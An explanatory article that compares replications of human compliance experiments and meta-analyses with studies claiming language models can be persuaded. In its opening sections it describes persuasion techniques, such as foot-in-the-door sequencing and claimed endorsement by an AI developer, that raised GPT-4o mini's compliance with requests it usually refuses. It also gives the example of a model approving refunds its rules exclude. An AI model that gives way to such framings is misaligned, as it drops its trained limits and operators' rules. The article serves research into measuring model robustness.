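# Human persuasion replications and claims that language models can be persuaded

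## How persuasion is tested on people and on language models

In social psychology, compliance means doing what another person asks when refusing would carry no penalty. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly by making the same request of strangers in two different ways and counting how many agree to each. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also comply with some requests and refuse others, and researchers have begun to run the same kind of experiment on them. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reported that persuasion techniques from research on people raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% across three models.

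Those techniques come from research on people, in a field where many findings fail to replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes attempts to repeat findings from 164 papers published from 2009 to 2018. Findings from about half of the papers (49.3%) replicated, and the median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the teams repeated only positive results. The papers also came from economics, education and political science as well as psychology, so the average doesn't show how well compliance techniques in particular replicate. Still, effects on people often shrink when someone repeats the experiment, which raises the question of how far to trust reports that the same techniques work on models.

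### An experiment on homeowners and an experiment on a chatbot

In a 1966 study, the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked homeowners in Palo Alto, California, to display a large road-safety sign. Some of the homeowners had agreed two weeks earlier to display a small sign with a similar message, while others had received no earlier request. According to Simply Psychology's *Compliance Techniques in Psychology*, 76% of those who had agreed to the small sign accepted the large one, compared with about 17% of those with no earlier request.

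The large sign is the target request, and the cold approach is the control condition. Each person says yes or no, and the share who say yes is the compliance rate. Chance should decide who gets which approach (random assignment), because otherwise one group might have more obliging people, causing a difference unrelated to the technique.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, applied the same design to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. One target request was for the model to insult the user, a harmless request that it usually declines. In one control condition, the user simply asked, and the model complied in 18.8% of 1,000 conversations. It complied in all 1,000 conversations of the matching persuasion condition, where the user first asked for a milder insult and got it. The experiment crossed two target requests with seven principles of persuasion and two conditions,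 for a total of 28,000 conversations. A second language model, the model judge, labelled each reply as compliant or not, and the researchers checked a sample of the labels by hand.

Random assignment matters much less in the chatbot version, although the two designs look alike. Freedman and Fraser needed it to balance more and less obliging homeowners across their groups. The 1,000 chatbot conversations all ran on one snapshot, a fixed and dated version of the model, which carried nothing over from one conversation to the next. This is closer to asking one person the same thing 1,000 times and wiping their memory after each answer. With no differences between individuals to balance, the main threat to the comparison is the wording of the control prompt.

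To test authority, Meincke and colleagues had the user say that a famous AI developer had vouched for the request. In the control prompt, the person vouching knew nothing about AI. The insult request succeeded 72.4% of the time with the developer and 31.9% with the unknown person, but the bare request, with nobody vouching for it, succeeded only 18.8% of the time. Some of the wording that the two authority prompts shared apparently raised the success rate too.

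### Why a model's replies vary, and why it refuses

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts those scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token at random. Before converting the scores, the software divides them by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while lower temperatures favour the most likely token. Near zero, a prompt gets almost the same reply each time, so its compliance rate would be close to 0% or 100%. Meincke and colleagues used the default of 1.0 to allow for variation. A compliance rate of 32% for a prompt therefore estimates the probability that the model snapshot they tested complies with that prompt at that temperature.

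Language models learn to refuse requests through training. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in vast amounts of human writing, then to follow instructions, and then to give the kinds of answers people want from it. Those answers include refusals to do certain things, such as insult the user or give out dangerous information, as Meincke and colleagues note. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency, and the words around a request can make it more or less likely. The opening of a reply seems to matter most. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which safety behaviour was concentrated in the first few tokens.

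Meincke and colleagues say they do not know why social cues in particular should change that tendency. They guess that human writing is full of people deferring to experts and returning favours, and that the human raters who help train models reward replies that follow social norms.

### Seven principles and two sequences

The principles in these experiments come from Robert Cialdini, a psychologist who trained alongside salespeople, fundraisers and recruiters to see what made people agree. He also co-authored the experiments on models. Older textbooks list only six principles because unity was added later.

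- Authority: people defer to experts and officials.
- Commitment: people who have taken a position or done a small thing try to stay consistent with it.
- Liking: people say yes more readily to someone they like, and praise or similarity can produce the liking.
- Reciprocity: people feel obliged to return a favour.
- Scarcity: people put a higher value on what is rare or about to run out.
- Social proof: people take their cue from what others like them are doing.
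- Unity: people favour those who share an identity with them, such as family or nationality.

An experiment can test a principle of persuasion only through an operationalisation, a particular wording or procedure that stands in for the general idea. To test authority, Bickman (1974), in *The Social Power of a Uniform*, had an experimenter dressed as a guard, a milkman or a civilian stop people in the street and ask them to pick up a paper bag, give a stranger a dime or move away from a bus stop. People complied more with the guard. A guard's uniform and a famous developer's endorsement both count as authority but have little else in common, so a result for one is weak evidence about the other. Meincke and colleagues caution that their figures apply only to their own operationalisations and do not show that any principle is stronger than the rest.

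Two techniques depend on the order of requests. In foot-in-the-door, the requester gets a small request granted and then makes a larger one, as Freedman and Fraser did with their signs. Textbooks usually explain this by commitment. In door-in-the-face, the requester makes a large request, which the person refuses, and then makes the smaller request they actually wanted granted. In the original 1975 experiment, 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request this way, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller request. The usual explanation is reciprocity, since the smaller request looks like a concession that deserves one in return.

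According to Simply Psychology, the foot-in-the-door technique typically needs a delay between the two requests when used on people, and it tends to fail when the same person makes both. GPT-4o mini received both requests from the same user, one straight after the other, and complied every time. This difference is a reason not to assume that the same mechanism is at work.

### Three outcomes behind one word

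"Persuadability" covers at least three outcomes. In one, the model grants a request it would otherwise refuse, as with the insult. This can happen without any change in what the model states about the world.

Another is changing a stated answer or belief. For example, a model gives the right date for an event, the user insists on a different one, and the model either changes its answer or keeps it. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) measures a similar change among model-driven agents that post and comment to one another, by marking where an agent explicitly says its stance has changed.

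The remaining outcome is a changed decision. For example, if a customer tells a moving story, a model that handles refund claims under written rules might approve a claim that the rules exclude.

Each outcome needs its own standard. The written rules determine the correct refund decision, so any departure from them is an error. A changed belief may not be an error if the user supplied good evidence. For a refused request, the experimenter can compare results with the control rate, but there is often no agreed view of how many conversations should have ended in a refusal. A model could also resist persuasion on one outcome but not on another, so evidence about insults does not apply to refunds without a separate test.

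### Measuring an effect and its spread

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model grants a request in 20% of conversations with the control prompt and 40% with the persuasive one. The lift, which is the persuasion rate minus the control rate, is 20 percentage points. The odds ratio compares odds, meaning the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. Here the odds are 0.40/0.60 = 0.67 with persuasion and 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 without, which gives a ratio of 2.67. Cohen's h, named after the statistician Jacob Cohen, compares the two rates on a scale that is stretched out near 0% and 100%:

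h = 2·arcsin√p1 − 2·arcsin√p2

Cohen's h is the difference between the persuasion rate (p1) and the control rate (p2) after each is converted to an angle in radians. Here, h = 1.37 − 0.93 = 0.44. By Cohen's rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

If the rates fall to 2% and 22%, the lift is still 20 points, but the odds ratio rises to 13.8 and h to 0.69. A company that wants to know how many extra requests its chatbot will grant needs the lift. The odds ratio or h may be more useful for comparing models with very different control rates. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) describe the same trade-off in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for medical reviews. Risk differences (medicine's name for lift) are easier to interpret, while relative measures tend to be more consistent from study to study. They also warn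 that authors often misread odds ratios. In the first example, someone might report the odds ratio of 2.67 as "2.7 times as likely", although the rate only doubled.

All three measures can be averaged over many tests, but the average can hide large differences among those tests. Heterogeneity is real variation in an effect across studies, prompts, requests or models, beyond what sampling error would produce. In the 28,000-conversation experiment, the average lift was 38.7 points, but it ranged from roughly zero to 99 points across the 14 combinations of principle and request.

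A 95% confidence interval around that average, calculated from the conversation counts, extends only about one point either way. It describes how precisely the experiment measured the average for those 14 prompt pairs, but doesn't predict the result for a fifteenth. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* notes that readers sometimes mistake a confidence interval for a measure of spread. A prediction interval gives the range for a new case. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, define 95% prediction intervals as those that, if built repeatedly, would capture the true effect in the next comparable study 95% of the time.

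The gap between the two intervals can be wide. IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues (2016), in *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, worked through seven trials of steroids for nasal polyps. Symptoms fell by 0.51 standard deviations on average, with a confidence interval from −0.96 to −0.07, so the average effect looks like a benefit. For the prediction interval they calculated

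−0.51 ± 2.45·√(τ² + SE²)

where τ² is the variance of the true effects between trials (0.148), SE is the standard error of the average (0.227) and 2.45 is the multiplier that goes with seven trials. The result runs from −1.60 to 0.58. A new trial could find no benefit, or harm, and they put the probability of that at 14.7%. Nor was this an unusual case: among 479 statistically significant medical meta-analyses with some heterogeneity, the prediction interval included zero in 72.4%.

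In experiments on models, running more conversations per prompt shrinks SE but does not change τ². Measuring how much the effect varies requires more prompts, requests and models. Even then, the interval applies only to new cases that resemble those tested, and later models with different safety training may not resemble them.

### What counts as repeating an experiment

*Kinds of Replication* (Derksen and Morawski, 2022) distinguishes direct from conceptual replication. A direct replication follows the original procedure as closely as possible to see whether the same result occurs. A conceptual replication tests the same idea with different procedures or materials.

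Psychologists disagree about whether direct or conceptual replication matters more. Those who favour direct replication want to know whether an effect exists before anyone builds a theory on it. Their critics reply that behaviour depends heavily on culture, period and setting, so a failed direct replication may be only weak evidence against the theory. They also argue that an idea is better supported when it passes many different tests than when one procedure keeps working.

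The critics' argument is somewhat weaker for language models. No replication with people is exact, as *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* acknowledges. But as long as the company keeps a model snapshot available, anyone can send it the same prompts at the same temperature, so that only the sampling differs. A change in culture therefore couldn't explain a failure to reproduce the effect, though a success would show only that those prompts still work on that model.

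Testing foot-in-the-door on a chatbot instead of Palo Alto homeowners changes the target, the requests, the requester and the delay all at once, so it is at most a loose conceptual replication. A poor replication record among people therefore does not refute a result on models. A model may have learned from text in which people write as though flattery and credentials work, whether or not they work on real people as well as textbooks claim. Likewise, even 100% compliance from a chatbot would not be evidence that Freedman and Fraser were right about homeowners.

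## Direct replications of human compliance experiments

Psychologists have directly replicated few of the classic compliance experiments. The effort involved is probably part of the reason, as Oliver Genschow, a psychologist at the University of Cologne, suggests in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Many of the experiments relied on confederates, trained assistants who approached strangers and followed a script. Most replication attempts have instead tested findings from the previous 10 to 20 years. The door-in-the-face experiment is an exception, and its effect was replicated.

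### Door-in-the-face

In 1975, confederates working for Cialdini's team stopped 72 students on the campus of Arizona State University and asked them to take a group of young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo. In the control group, which heard only this request, 16.7% agreed. In a group that had first refused to counsel young offenders for two hours a week over two years, 50.0% agreed.

A third group heard about both options together and could choose either, and 25% chose the zoo trip. This group tested a rival explanation, that students agree to the zoo trip because it looks small beside two years of counselling. These students saw the same contrast but had not refused a request first, and their compliance rate was about 8 percentage points above the control rate, compared with 33 points for those who had refused first.

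In the main result, 12 of the 24 students in one group agreed, compared with 4 of 24 in the other. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 58 percentage points, so the experiment gave good evidence of an effect but a very imprecise estimate of its size.

In *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) report a preregistered replication that used the same requests as the 1975 study. Their confederates approached 410 people on the Cologne campus, more than five times the original sample, and compliance rates were similar to the original ones. People who had refused the large request agreed to the target request more often than people who heard only the target request. They also agreed more often than people who had first heard another small request, so hearing an earlier request does not by itself explain the effect.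 Genschow and colleagues take this as support for the reciprocity explanation, but guilt about having refused would predict much the same pattern.

The Cologne experiment seems to be the only direct replication of the 1975 paper. FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no others.

### Foot-in-the-door

In their first experiment, which preceded the road-sign study, Freedman and Fraser telephoned housewives and asked to send a team of men into their homes to list and classify every household product. Of the women with no earlier contact, 22.2% agreed, compared with 52.8% of those who had answered a few questions about soap some days earlier. About 33% accepted the visit in a group who had agreed to answer questions but never had to. In another group, who had only heard a description of the organisation, about 28%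 accepted, so familiarity with the caller explains little of the 31-point increase.

The lift in the road-sign experiment was even larger, at 59 points, but the two groups had just 25 and 24 people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 37 to 82 points. Even when the small request was to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful, which has little to do with road safety, 47% accepted the large sign, a lift of about 31 points.

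In *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski report that no later study has matched the original effect. They directly replicated the experiment in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. The technique worked in Ukraine in 2003, but it had no significant effect in Poland that year or in either country in 2013. They describe a drop in compliance over time. But a significant result in one test and a non-significant result in another don't show that the effect differed between them, since the two estimates may fall just on either side of the threshold. And if the technique had no effect, four independent tests at the usual 5% level would still produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time.

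An older set of failures concerns blood donation. *Blood Donation and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique* (Foss and Dempsey, 1979) reports three experiments run in university dormitories shortly before a mobile blood-collection unit visited. They were conceptual replications of Freedman and Fraser because they used new requests and a new setting. The first also modified a 1976 blood-donation experiment in which Cialdini and a colleague had found no effect.

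| Experiment | Contact | Small request | Agreed to donate after small request | Agreed to donate, control | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In person | Display a poster | 27 of 50 (54%) | 10 of 19 (53%) | 1 point |
| 2 | By telephone | Answer questions, display a poster or recruit four friends | 21 of 80 (26%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 6 points |
| 3 | In person | Same three as experiment 2 | 38 of 95 (40%) | 11 of 36 (31%) | 9 points |

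None of the three increases in compliance is statistically significant. Foss and Dempsey concluded that the technique does not work for blood donation, but their data don't support so strong a conclusion. Across the experiments combined, 38% of people complied with the technique and 32% without it, an increase of about 6 points with a confidence interval from −5 to 18. That rules out an increase as large as Freedman and Fraser's but not a modest one. Foss and Dempsey acknowledged that their samples were small, at about 31 people per condition, but argued that a small effect would be useless to a blood service. If 12% of people donate when simply asked, raising that by a quarter brings in only 3 more donors per 100 people and requires twice as many contacts. This is a good reason for the Red Cross not to use the technique, but it doesn't settle whether the effect exists.

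Foss and Dempsey also recorded who turned up to give blood. One result stood out in the third experiment. Recruiters again reached 32 people who had been asked to display a poster, and 10 of them turned up, compared with 2 of 36 in the control group. Foss and Dempsey attribute this to previous donors, who made up 47% of the poster group and 37% of the control group. That is hard to accept, because 24% of previous donors and 8% of other people turned up in the same experiment. A ten-point imbalance in donor history should therefore produce a gap of less than two points, but the observed gap was 26 points. Chance is a more likely explanation, because they compared nine experimental groups on two outcomes each.

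Evidence on the timing of the two requests is also mixed. *When Manipulation Backfires* (1999) compared an immediate second request with one made two days later, by either the same person or someone new. The technique raised compliance in three of the four combinations, but when the same person asked again immediately, compliance fell below the control rate. In the first blood-donor experiment, that combination produced about the same compliance as the control group (11 of 20 people, or 55%, against 53%). Meta-analyses have since found that the delay makes little difference.

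### Hotel towels and signatures

In the best-known field test of social proof, Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius reported in 2008 that hotel guests reused their towels more often when a card said that most other guests did so than when it appealed only to the environment. Bohner and Schlüter later tried similar cards in two German hotels. Guests reused their towels at high rates whatever the card said, and the social-proof message did no better than the environmental one.

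High towel reuse leaves less room for a message to increase it, so the German result may partly reflect the setting. The result may also conflict less with the original than it seems to. A later Bayesian synthesis combined the evidence from the towel experiments, instead of counting successes and failures, and found overall support for a modest effect.

A 2012 paper tested commitment in a looser sense. It reported that people cheated less when they signed a declaration of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. The same researchers, with others, later ran several conceptual replications and a much larger direct one, and reported in 2020 that these had failed to reproduce the effect. The journal retracted the original paper in 2021, after outside analysts found strong evidence that someone had fabricated the data in its field experiment.

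### Free choice and the unwelcome essay

The largest replication in this area tested cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are supposed to feel when their thoughts or actions clash. The standard test is forced compliance, which psychologists now usually call induced compliance. An experimenter gets students to write an essay in favour of a policy they oppose, telling some that writing it is entirely up to them and instructing the others to do it. The experimenter then measures the students' opinion of the policy, rather than whether they grant a request. According to the theory, students who had no choice can blame the experimenter, but those who chose freely can resolve the clash only by moving their opinion towards what they wrote. Researchers have since given GPT-4o a version of the task.

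*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) was based on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper. In that experiment, thirty students who opposed an alcohol ban on campus wrote essays, ten in each of three conditions. Those who freely wrote in favour of the ban changed their opinions most. The effect was 2.40 in Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. This is far larger than the typical effect in social psychology, which is about 0.3 or 0.4.

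The new study recruited 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Vaidis and colleagues call it a "constructive" replication because it stayed close to the original but fixed known weaknesses. Most laboratories used a rise in tuition fees as the essay topic. A control group in 1983 had written in favour of their own view, which can strengthen that view, so one control group in the new study wrote about other policies that a university committee should look into. In the free-choice conditions, the experimenters did not know which essay a student had to write.

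After exclusions, 3,822 students remained in the main analysis. On a scale from 1 to 9, where higher numbers mean more support for the policy, the averages were:

- 2.60 for students who freely wrote in favour of it
- 2.66 for students told to write in favour of it
- 2.14 for students who freely wrote about something else.

Free choice made no detectable difference (d = −0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04), but writing the unwelcome essay had an effect of 0.26 compared with writing the neutral one. The result stayed the same when Vaidis and colleagues excluded students who had refused or ignored the instructions, and when they averaged four questions about the policy instead of using one.

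Most laboratories had also measured opinions at least a week earlier. Support rose by 1.00 point among the free-choice essay writers and by 0.47 points among students who had written about something else. The neutral essay was worth including because it showed that nearly half of the free-choice group's change would have occurred without the essay in favour.

It is unclear why the essay worked. Students may have wanted to reduce a clash between their words and their views, as dissonance theory holds. Or they may have persuaded themselves while thinking up arguments, which requires no discomfort. Students who argued against their own view reported feeling more conflicted than the neutral group. But among those who wrote freely, students who felt more conflicted supported the policy less afterwards, which is the opposite of what one would expect if discomfort drove the change of opinion.

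### What a failed repeat can mean

One possibility is that the original finding was false, or far too large. Small samples make this likely even when everyone is honest. In a simple comparison of two groups with n people in each, the smallest difference that reaches significance is

d = t·√(2/n)

where t is the cut-off for significance. For ten people per group, t is 2.10 and d comes to 0.94. If the true effect were 0.3, an experiment of that size could succeed only by overestimating it threefold, and journals prefer to publish successes. In *Blood Donation and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique*, Foss and Dempsey were already blaming this preference for the reputation of foot-in-the-door in 1979. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, list about 100 earlier induced-compliance experiments. The largest had 70 people per condition, most had fewer than 25, and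 none was preregistered.

Alternatively, the replication may not have made students in the low-choice group feel that they had little choice. Critics of the dissonance study pointed out that these students, who were told to write the essay, rated their freedom to decline at 4.44 out of 9, near the middle of the scale. If they felt fairly free, they might have experienced dissonance too, and both groups would have changed their opinions equally. Sleegers and colleagues reply that nine earlier studies had even higher ratings in their low-choice groups and still reported the effect. But those studies offer limited support because they come from the same small-sample literature that Sleegers and colleagues distrust. Their better evidence is that students in the free-choice condition rated their freedom higher, at 6.50. If choice matters by degrees, a gap that wide should have produced at least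 a slight difference in opinion between the groups. The theory's supporters disagree about whether choice matters by degrees or only below some threshold, which makes the objection hard to test.

Foss and Dempsey tested a similar worry, that displaying a poster was too small a favour to change how people saw themselves, by asking some students to recruit four friends as donors. In the second experiment, 31% of those students later agreed to give blood, compared with 20% of the control group. In the third, the rate was 31% in both groups. The groups were again small, but Foss and Dempsey at least tested their explanation instead of only using it to defend the theory.

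A changed setting can also make an effect disappear. Consent forms now stress that taking part is voluntary, which may have made every student in the dissonance study feel freer than students did in 1983. Some have also suggested the pandemic as a cause, but Sleegers and colleagues ask whether anyone would have mentioned it if the replication had succeeded. They accept that the laboratory setting may have changed over the decades, but note that researchers using similar procedures had published positive results until shortly before the replication. Settings also varied across the 19 countries, yet the effect did not differ significantly between laboratories. Setting is a more plausible explanation for the foot-in-the-door results in Ukraine, where the same team found an effect in one decade and not in the next, although chance could explain that too.

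Whether chance could plausibly explain a failed replication depends on the sample size. If asking students to display a poster really raised agreement to donate blood by 15 percentage points, an experiment the size of the first blood-donor study would detect the effect only about one time in five, so its failure to find one is weak evidence against it. Vaidis and colleagues planned for a 95% chance of detecting effects in all four of their main tests, even if the effect sizes were only 0.20 and 0.25. They then recruited more than twice as many students as they needed, so chance is not a plausible explanation for their result on free choice.

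### Which techniques have a direct repeat behind them

Door-in-the-face has the best record of these techniques, although that record consists of one successful replication on one campus. A direct replication of foot-in-the-door mostly failed. The technique probably has some effect in some circumstances, but increases of 30 to 60 points are unlikely. The effect of the towel message remains uncertain, and signing at the top no longer has any support. The evidence on dissonance is strong enough to show that arguing for an unwelcome policy shifts opinions a little, and that being free to refuse adds no measurable effect in this procedure.

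Direct replications seem to be much rarer for authority, liking, scarcity and unity. Psychologists have partly replicated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give electric shocks to a stranger, but those concern orders from someone in charge, which are quite different from a request for a dime by a passer-by in a guard's uniform. For reciprocity, the Cologne result is evidence about concessions only, and not about gifts or favours, which are the more familiar way of making someone feel obliged. For most of the seven principles that researchers have tried on language models, there is little direct evidence on whether the original human experiments would replicate.

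## Human meta-analyses and large field trials

Few teams have repeated the classic compliance experiments exactly, but many have tested the same techniques with different requests and settings. A meta-analysis averages the effects from such experiments, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. The average effects for door-in-the-face and foot-in-the-door are positive but much smaller than in the original experiments.

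### What remains of the two sequences

Meta-analyses of door-in-the-face since 1984 have found average correlations of 0.07 to 0.15, according to the literature review in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. One from 2001 found an odds ratio of 1.46. If two groups of equal size agree about half the time overall, a correlation of 0.15 is an increase of about 15 percentage points in compliance. The increase is somewhat smaller when agreement is rarer. In the 1975 experiment, the odds ratio was 5, and compliance rose 33 points from a control rate of 16.7%. An odds ratio of 1.46 would have raised it by only about 6 points, to about 23%.

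Feeley's *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) separates agreeing to a request from carrying it out. The technique's correlation with agreeing was 0.14 across 89 comparisons, and its correlation with carrying out the request was 0.08 across 53. Some of the extra people who agree probably never follow through. The effect on agreement did not change over the period and the effect on behaviour grew, which suggests people have not learned to see through the technique.

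The technique also depends on several conditions. The same person has to make both requests, or at least stay present for the second, with no delay between them. It works for prosocial causes, and an opening request that seems excessive or illegitimate can push compliance below the control rate. The 1975 zoo request met these conditions. It also went to students, few of whom agreed when asked without the larger request first. Feeley found a stronger effect on agreement in student samples and when few people in the control group agreed. This may be why Genschow and colleagues obtained compliance rates close to the original ones although the average effect is small. It is unlikely to be the whole reason, because *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard and colleagues, 1984) reports that the effect was small even under optimal conditions.

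The same 1984 meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.17 for foot-in-the-door. Freedman and Fraser's results correspond to correlations of about 0.32 in their telephone experiment and about 0.59 in their road-sign experiment. Foot-in-the-door also worked only when the request served a prosocial cause, and its effect depended on whether the requester offered an incentive with the small request.

Both techniques work on average, but their effects in a typical test are far smaller than in the textbook examples. Even the pooled figures may be too high, because a meta-analysis can't include unreported experiments.

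### How selective reporting inflates an average

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a technique raises compliance by 5 points, from 30% to 35%, and that 100 teams test it with 44 people in each group. The standard error of each team's result is about 10 points, so an increase must be roughly 20 points to be statistically significant. About 7 teams get such a result, and only because chance exaggerated the effect. Now suppose journals publish every significant result but only one in ten of the others.

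| Result | Experiments | Average lift | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant increase | 7 | 24 points | 7 |
| Anything else | 93 | 3.5 points | 9 |

The average of the published experiments is

(7 × 24 + 9 × 3.5) / 16 = 12.5 points

which is two and a half times the true lift. Pooling also makes this wrong answer look precise. The 95% confidence interval for the 16 published experiments runs from about 8 to 17 points, so it excludes the true value. If each group had 4,400 people instead, the standard error would be about 1 point. Nearly every team would then get a significant result, and the same publishing habits would do almost no harm.

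A meta-analyst who knew that nine in ten of the other results were missing could bring the average back to 5 points by counting each published one ten times. If the analyst assumed that only half were missing, the corrected average would still be about 9. In practice nobody knows the proportion, so analysts have to estimate it from the published results, for example from a shortage of non-significant findings or a tendency for smaller studies to show larger effects.

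Researchers can also report selectively within a study by trying several analyses and keeping the one that best supports their hypothesis. Vosgerau, Simonsohn and colleagues (2019) calculated that if this raises the false-positive rate of each study from the usual 5% to just 8%, pooling ten such studies produces a false positive 83% of the time. The rate rises because a bias that always favours the hypothesis doesn't cancel out across studies the way random errors tend to.

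*No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 studies of attempts to get people to save energy, recycle or reuse towels without paying them. Before correction, the average benefit was 0.34 standard deviations in studies with fewer than 100 people per condition, 0.14 in those with 100 to 500, and 0.03 in larger ones. After correction, the overall average was zero.

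Two of their categories resemble principles that researchers have tried on language models. After correction, the average benefit of asking people for a commitment fell from 0.43 to 0.09, and the benefit of comparing them with others, a form of social proof, fell from 0.08 to 0.01. The commitment result is very uncertain, since it comes from only ten estimates and its corrected range runs from a slight backfire to a benefit of 0.52.

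The correction is also open to doubt because it relied almost entirely on the relationship between a study's precision and its effect. Small studies may really have larger effects, for example because they involve more intensive contact with each person. When Hardaker and colleagues left out the models that use this relationship, the average benefit was 0.06 and the evidence favoured neither an effect nor its absence.

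### Pooled averages against new replications

A more direct check is to compare a meta-analysis with a large replication of the same effect. *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects* (Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, 2020) did this for 15 psychological effects. The two estimates differed significantly for 12 of them, and the meta-analytic effects were almost three times as large on average. Three methods of correcting for bias did little to reduce the difference.

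Kvarven and colleagues see publication bias and selective reporting as the likely cause. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, doubt that these can explain all of the gap. They tried an extreme correction that drops every significant result in the expected direction and averages the rest. In the made-up example above, this would give 3.5 points, less than the true lift. Yet in 62% of the 13 meta-analyses where they could apply it, the corrected average was still larger than the replication estimate.

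This is a good argument, but it assumes that selection depends only on whether a result is significant. If researchers also prefer to report the larger of their non-significant results, the effects in the remaining studies are inflated too.

Lewis and colleagues suggest that differences in materials explain part of the gap. Researchers who run a single study often tailor it to their participants, whereas a multi-laboratory project usually gives everyone the same materials. One project tested whether imagining a conversation with a member of another group makes people more willing to have a real one. The original participants were British non-Muslims who imagined talking to a British Muslim. In the replication, 34 of 35 sites kept Muslims as the other group, although the sites were in nine countries where attitudes to Muslims probably differ. In separate experiments on how people learn categories,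 two of the same researchers first found an effect of 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 1.49 in the original study. After they removed a few minor differences in method, the effect rose to 0.71.

The meta-analyses still helped show which effects were larger, since the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.72. A pooled average may therefore rank effects fairly well but estimate their size poorly. However, the factor of three can't be used to correct estimates for compliance techniques, because the 15 effects were simply those for which someone had organised a large replication.

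### Nudges in journals and in government

The best evidence on selective reporting comes from trials of nudges, because two government teams kept records of every trial they ran. A nudge is a small change in how someone presents a choice, such as a reminder, a simpler letter or a note about what most other people do. It forbids nothing and barely changes financial incentives.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudges published in academic journals with 126 government trials by two nudge units, which covered 23 million people in the United States. The journal nudges raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the government trials.

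In their 2020 working paper, DellaVigna and Linos report a median of 484 people per treatment in the academic studies, enough to reliably detect an effect of 6.3 points. The government trials had a median of 10,006, enough to detect 0.8 points. The small samples left the academic average open to inflation. They estimated that academics wrote up and published only about one in ten trials without a significant result. Correcting for this reduced the academic average to 3.2 points, though with a standard error of 1.9.

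The working paper concluded that publication bias could account for the whole difference in effects between journal and government trials. The final version reduced this to about 70% and attributed most of the rest to differences in the nudges. For example, academics more often approached people in person, while government teams mostly sent letters and emails. Having academics involved did not seem to matter, since government trials with university researchers on the team had an average effect of 1.0 point.

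Some of the academic results were also wrong. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2022), in *Meaningless Means #2*, traced the three largest effects to one supermarket experiment on organic bananas. It compared purchases by shoppers who heard a message with sales from the week before, instead of using a randomly assigned control group. In response, DellaVigna and Linos checked the larger half of their academic estimates. Dropping the problematic studies reduced the average from 8.7 to 6.4 points, which is still more than four times the government figure.

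The 1.4-point figure probably understates what nudges can do, because the government teams could rarely change defaults (what happens to people who do nothing). DellaVigna and Linos note that defaults tend to have larger effects. But 1.4 points is a better forecast for an ordinary letter than the academic average. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the government result, the median answer was 4 points, while people who ran nudge trials professionally predicted 1.95.

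### The dispute over the average nudge

Most meta-analysts have no complete record of trials, so they must rely on statistical corrections, which can give very different answers from the same data. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. They found moderate publication bias but based their main conclusion on the uncorrected average.

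Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data. They combined many models that correct for publication bias, giving the most weight to those that predicted the data best. The average effect fell to 0.04, and they concluded that no evidence remained that nudges work. The data didn't show that nudges fail, either. The Bayes factor, which compares how well "no average effect" and "some average effect" predict the data, was 0.95, where 1 means that both predict it equally well. For nudges that only provide information, though, the evidence against an average effect was strong.

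Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and obtained averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They emphasized the spread of effects more than the averages. If publication bias is severe, the average is 0.08, but 95% of the effects lie within 1.00 of it. Some nudges would then work very well and others would backfire badly, although the researchers caution that uneven publication bias may have produced much of this variation.

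Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) raises a more recent objection about the shape of that spread, pointing out that 91% of the published effects are positive. The correction models behind the near-zero averages assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. A curve centred near zero implies about as many harmful nudges as helpful ones, so the models treat the missing harmful ones as unpublished. But the data alone can't show whether harmful nudges went unpublished or whether most nudges do almost nothing, a few do a lot and hardly any backfire.

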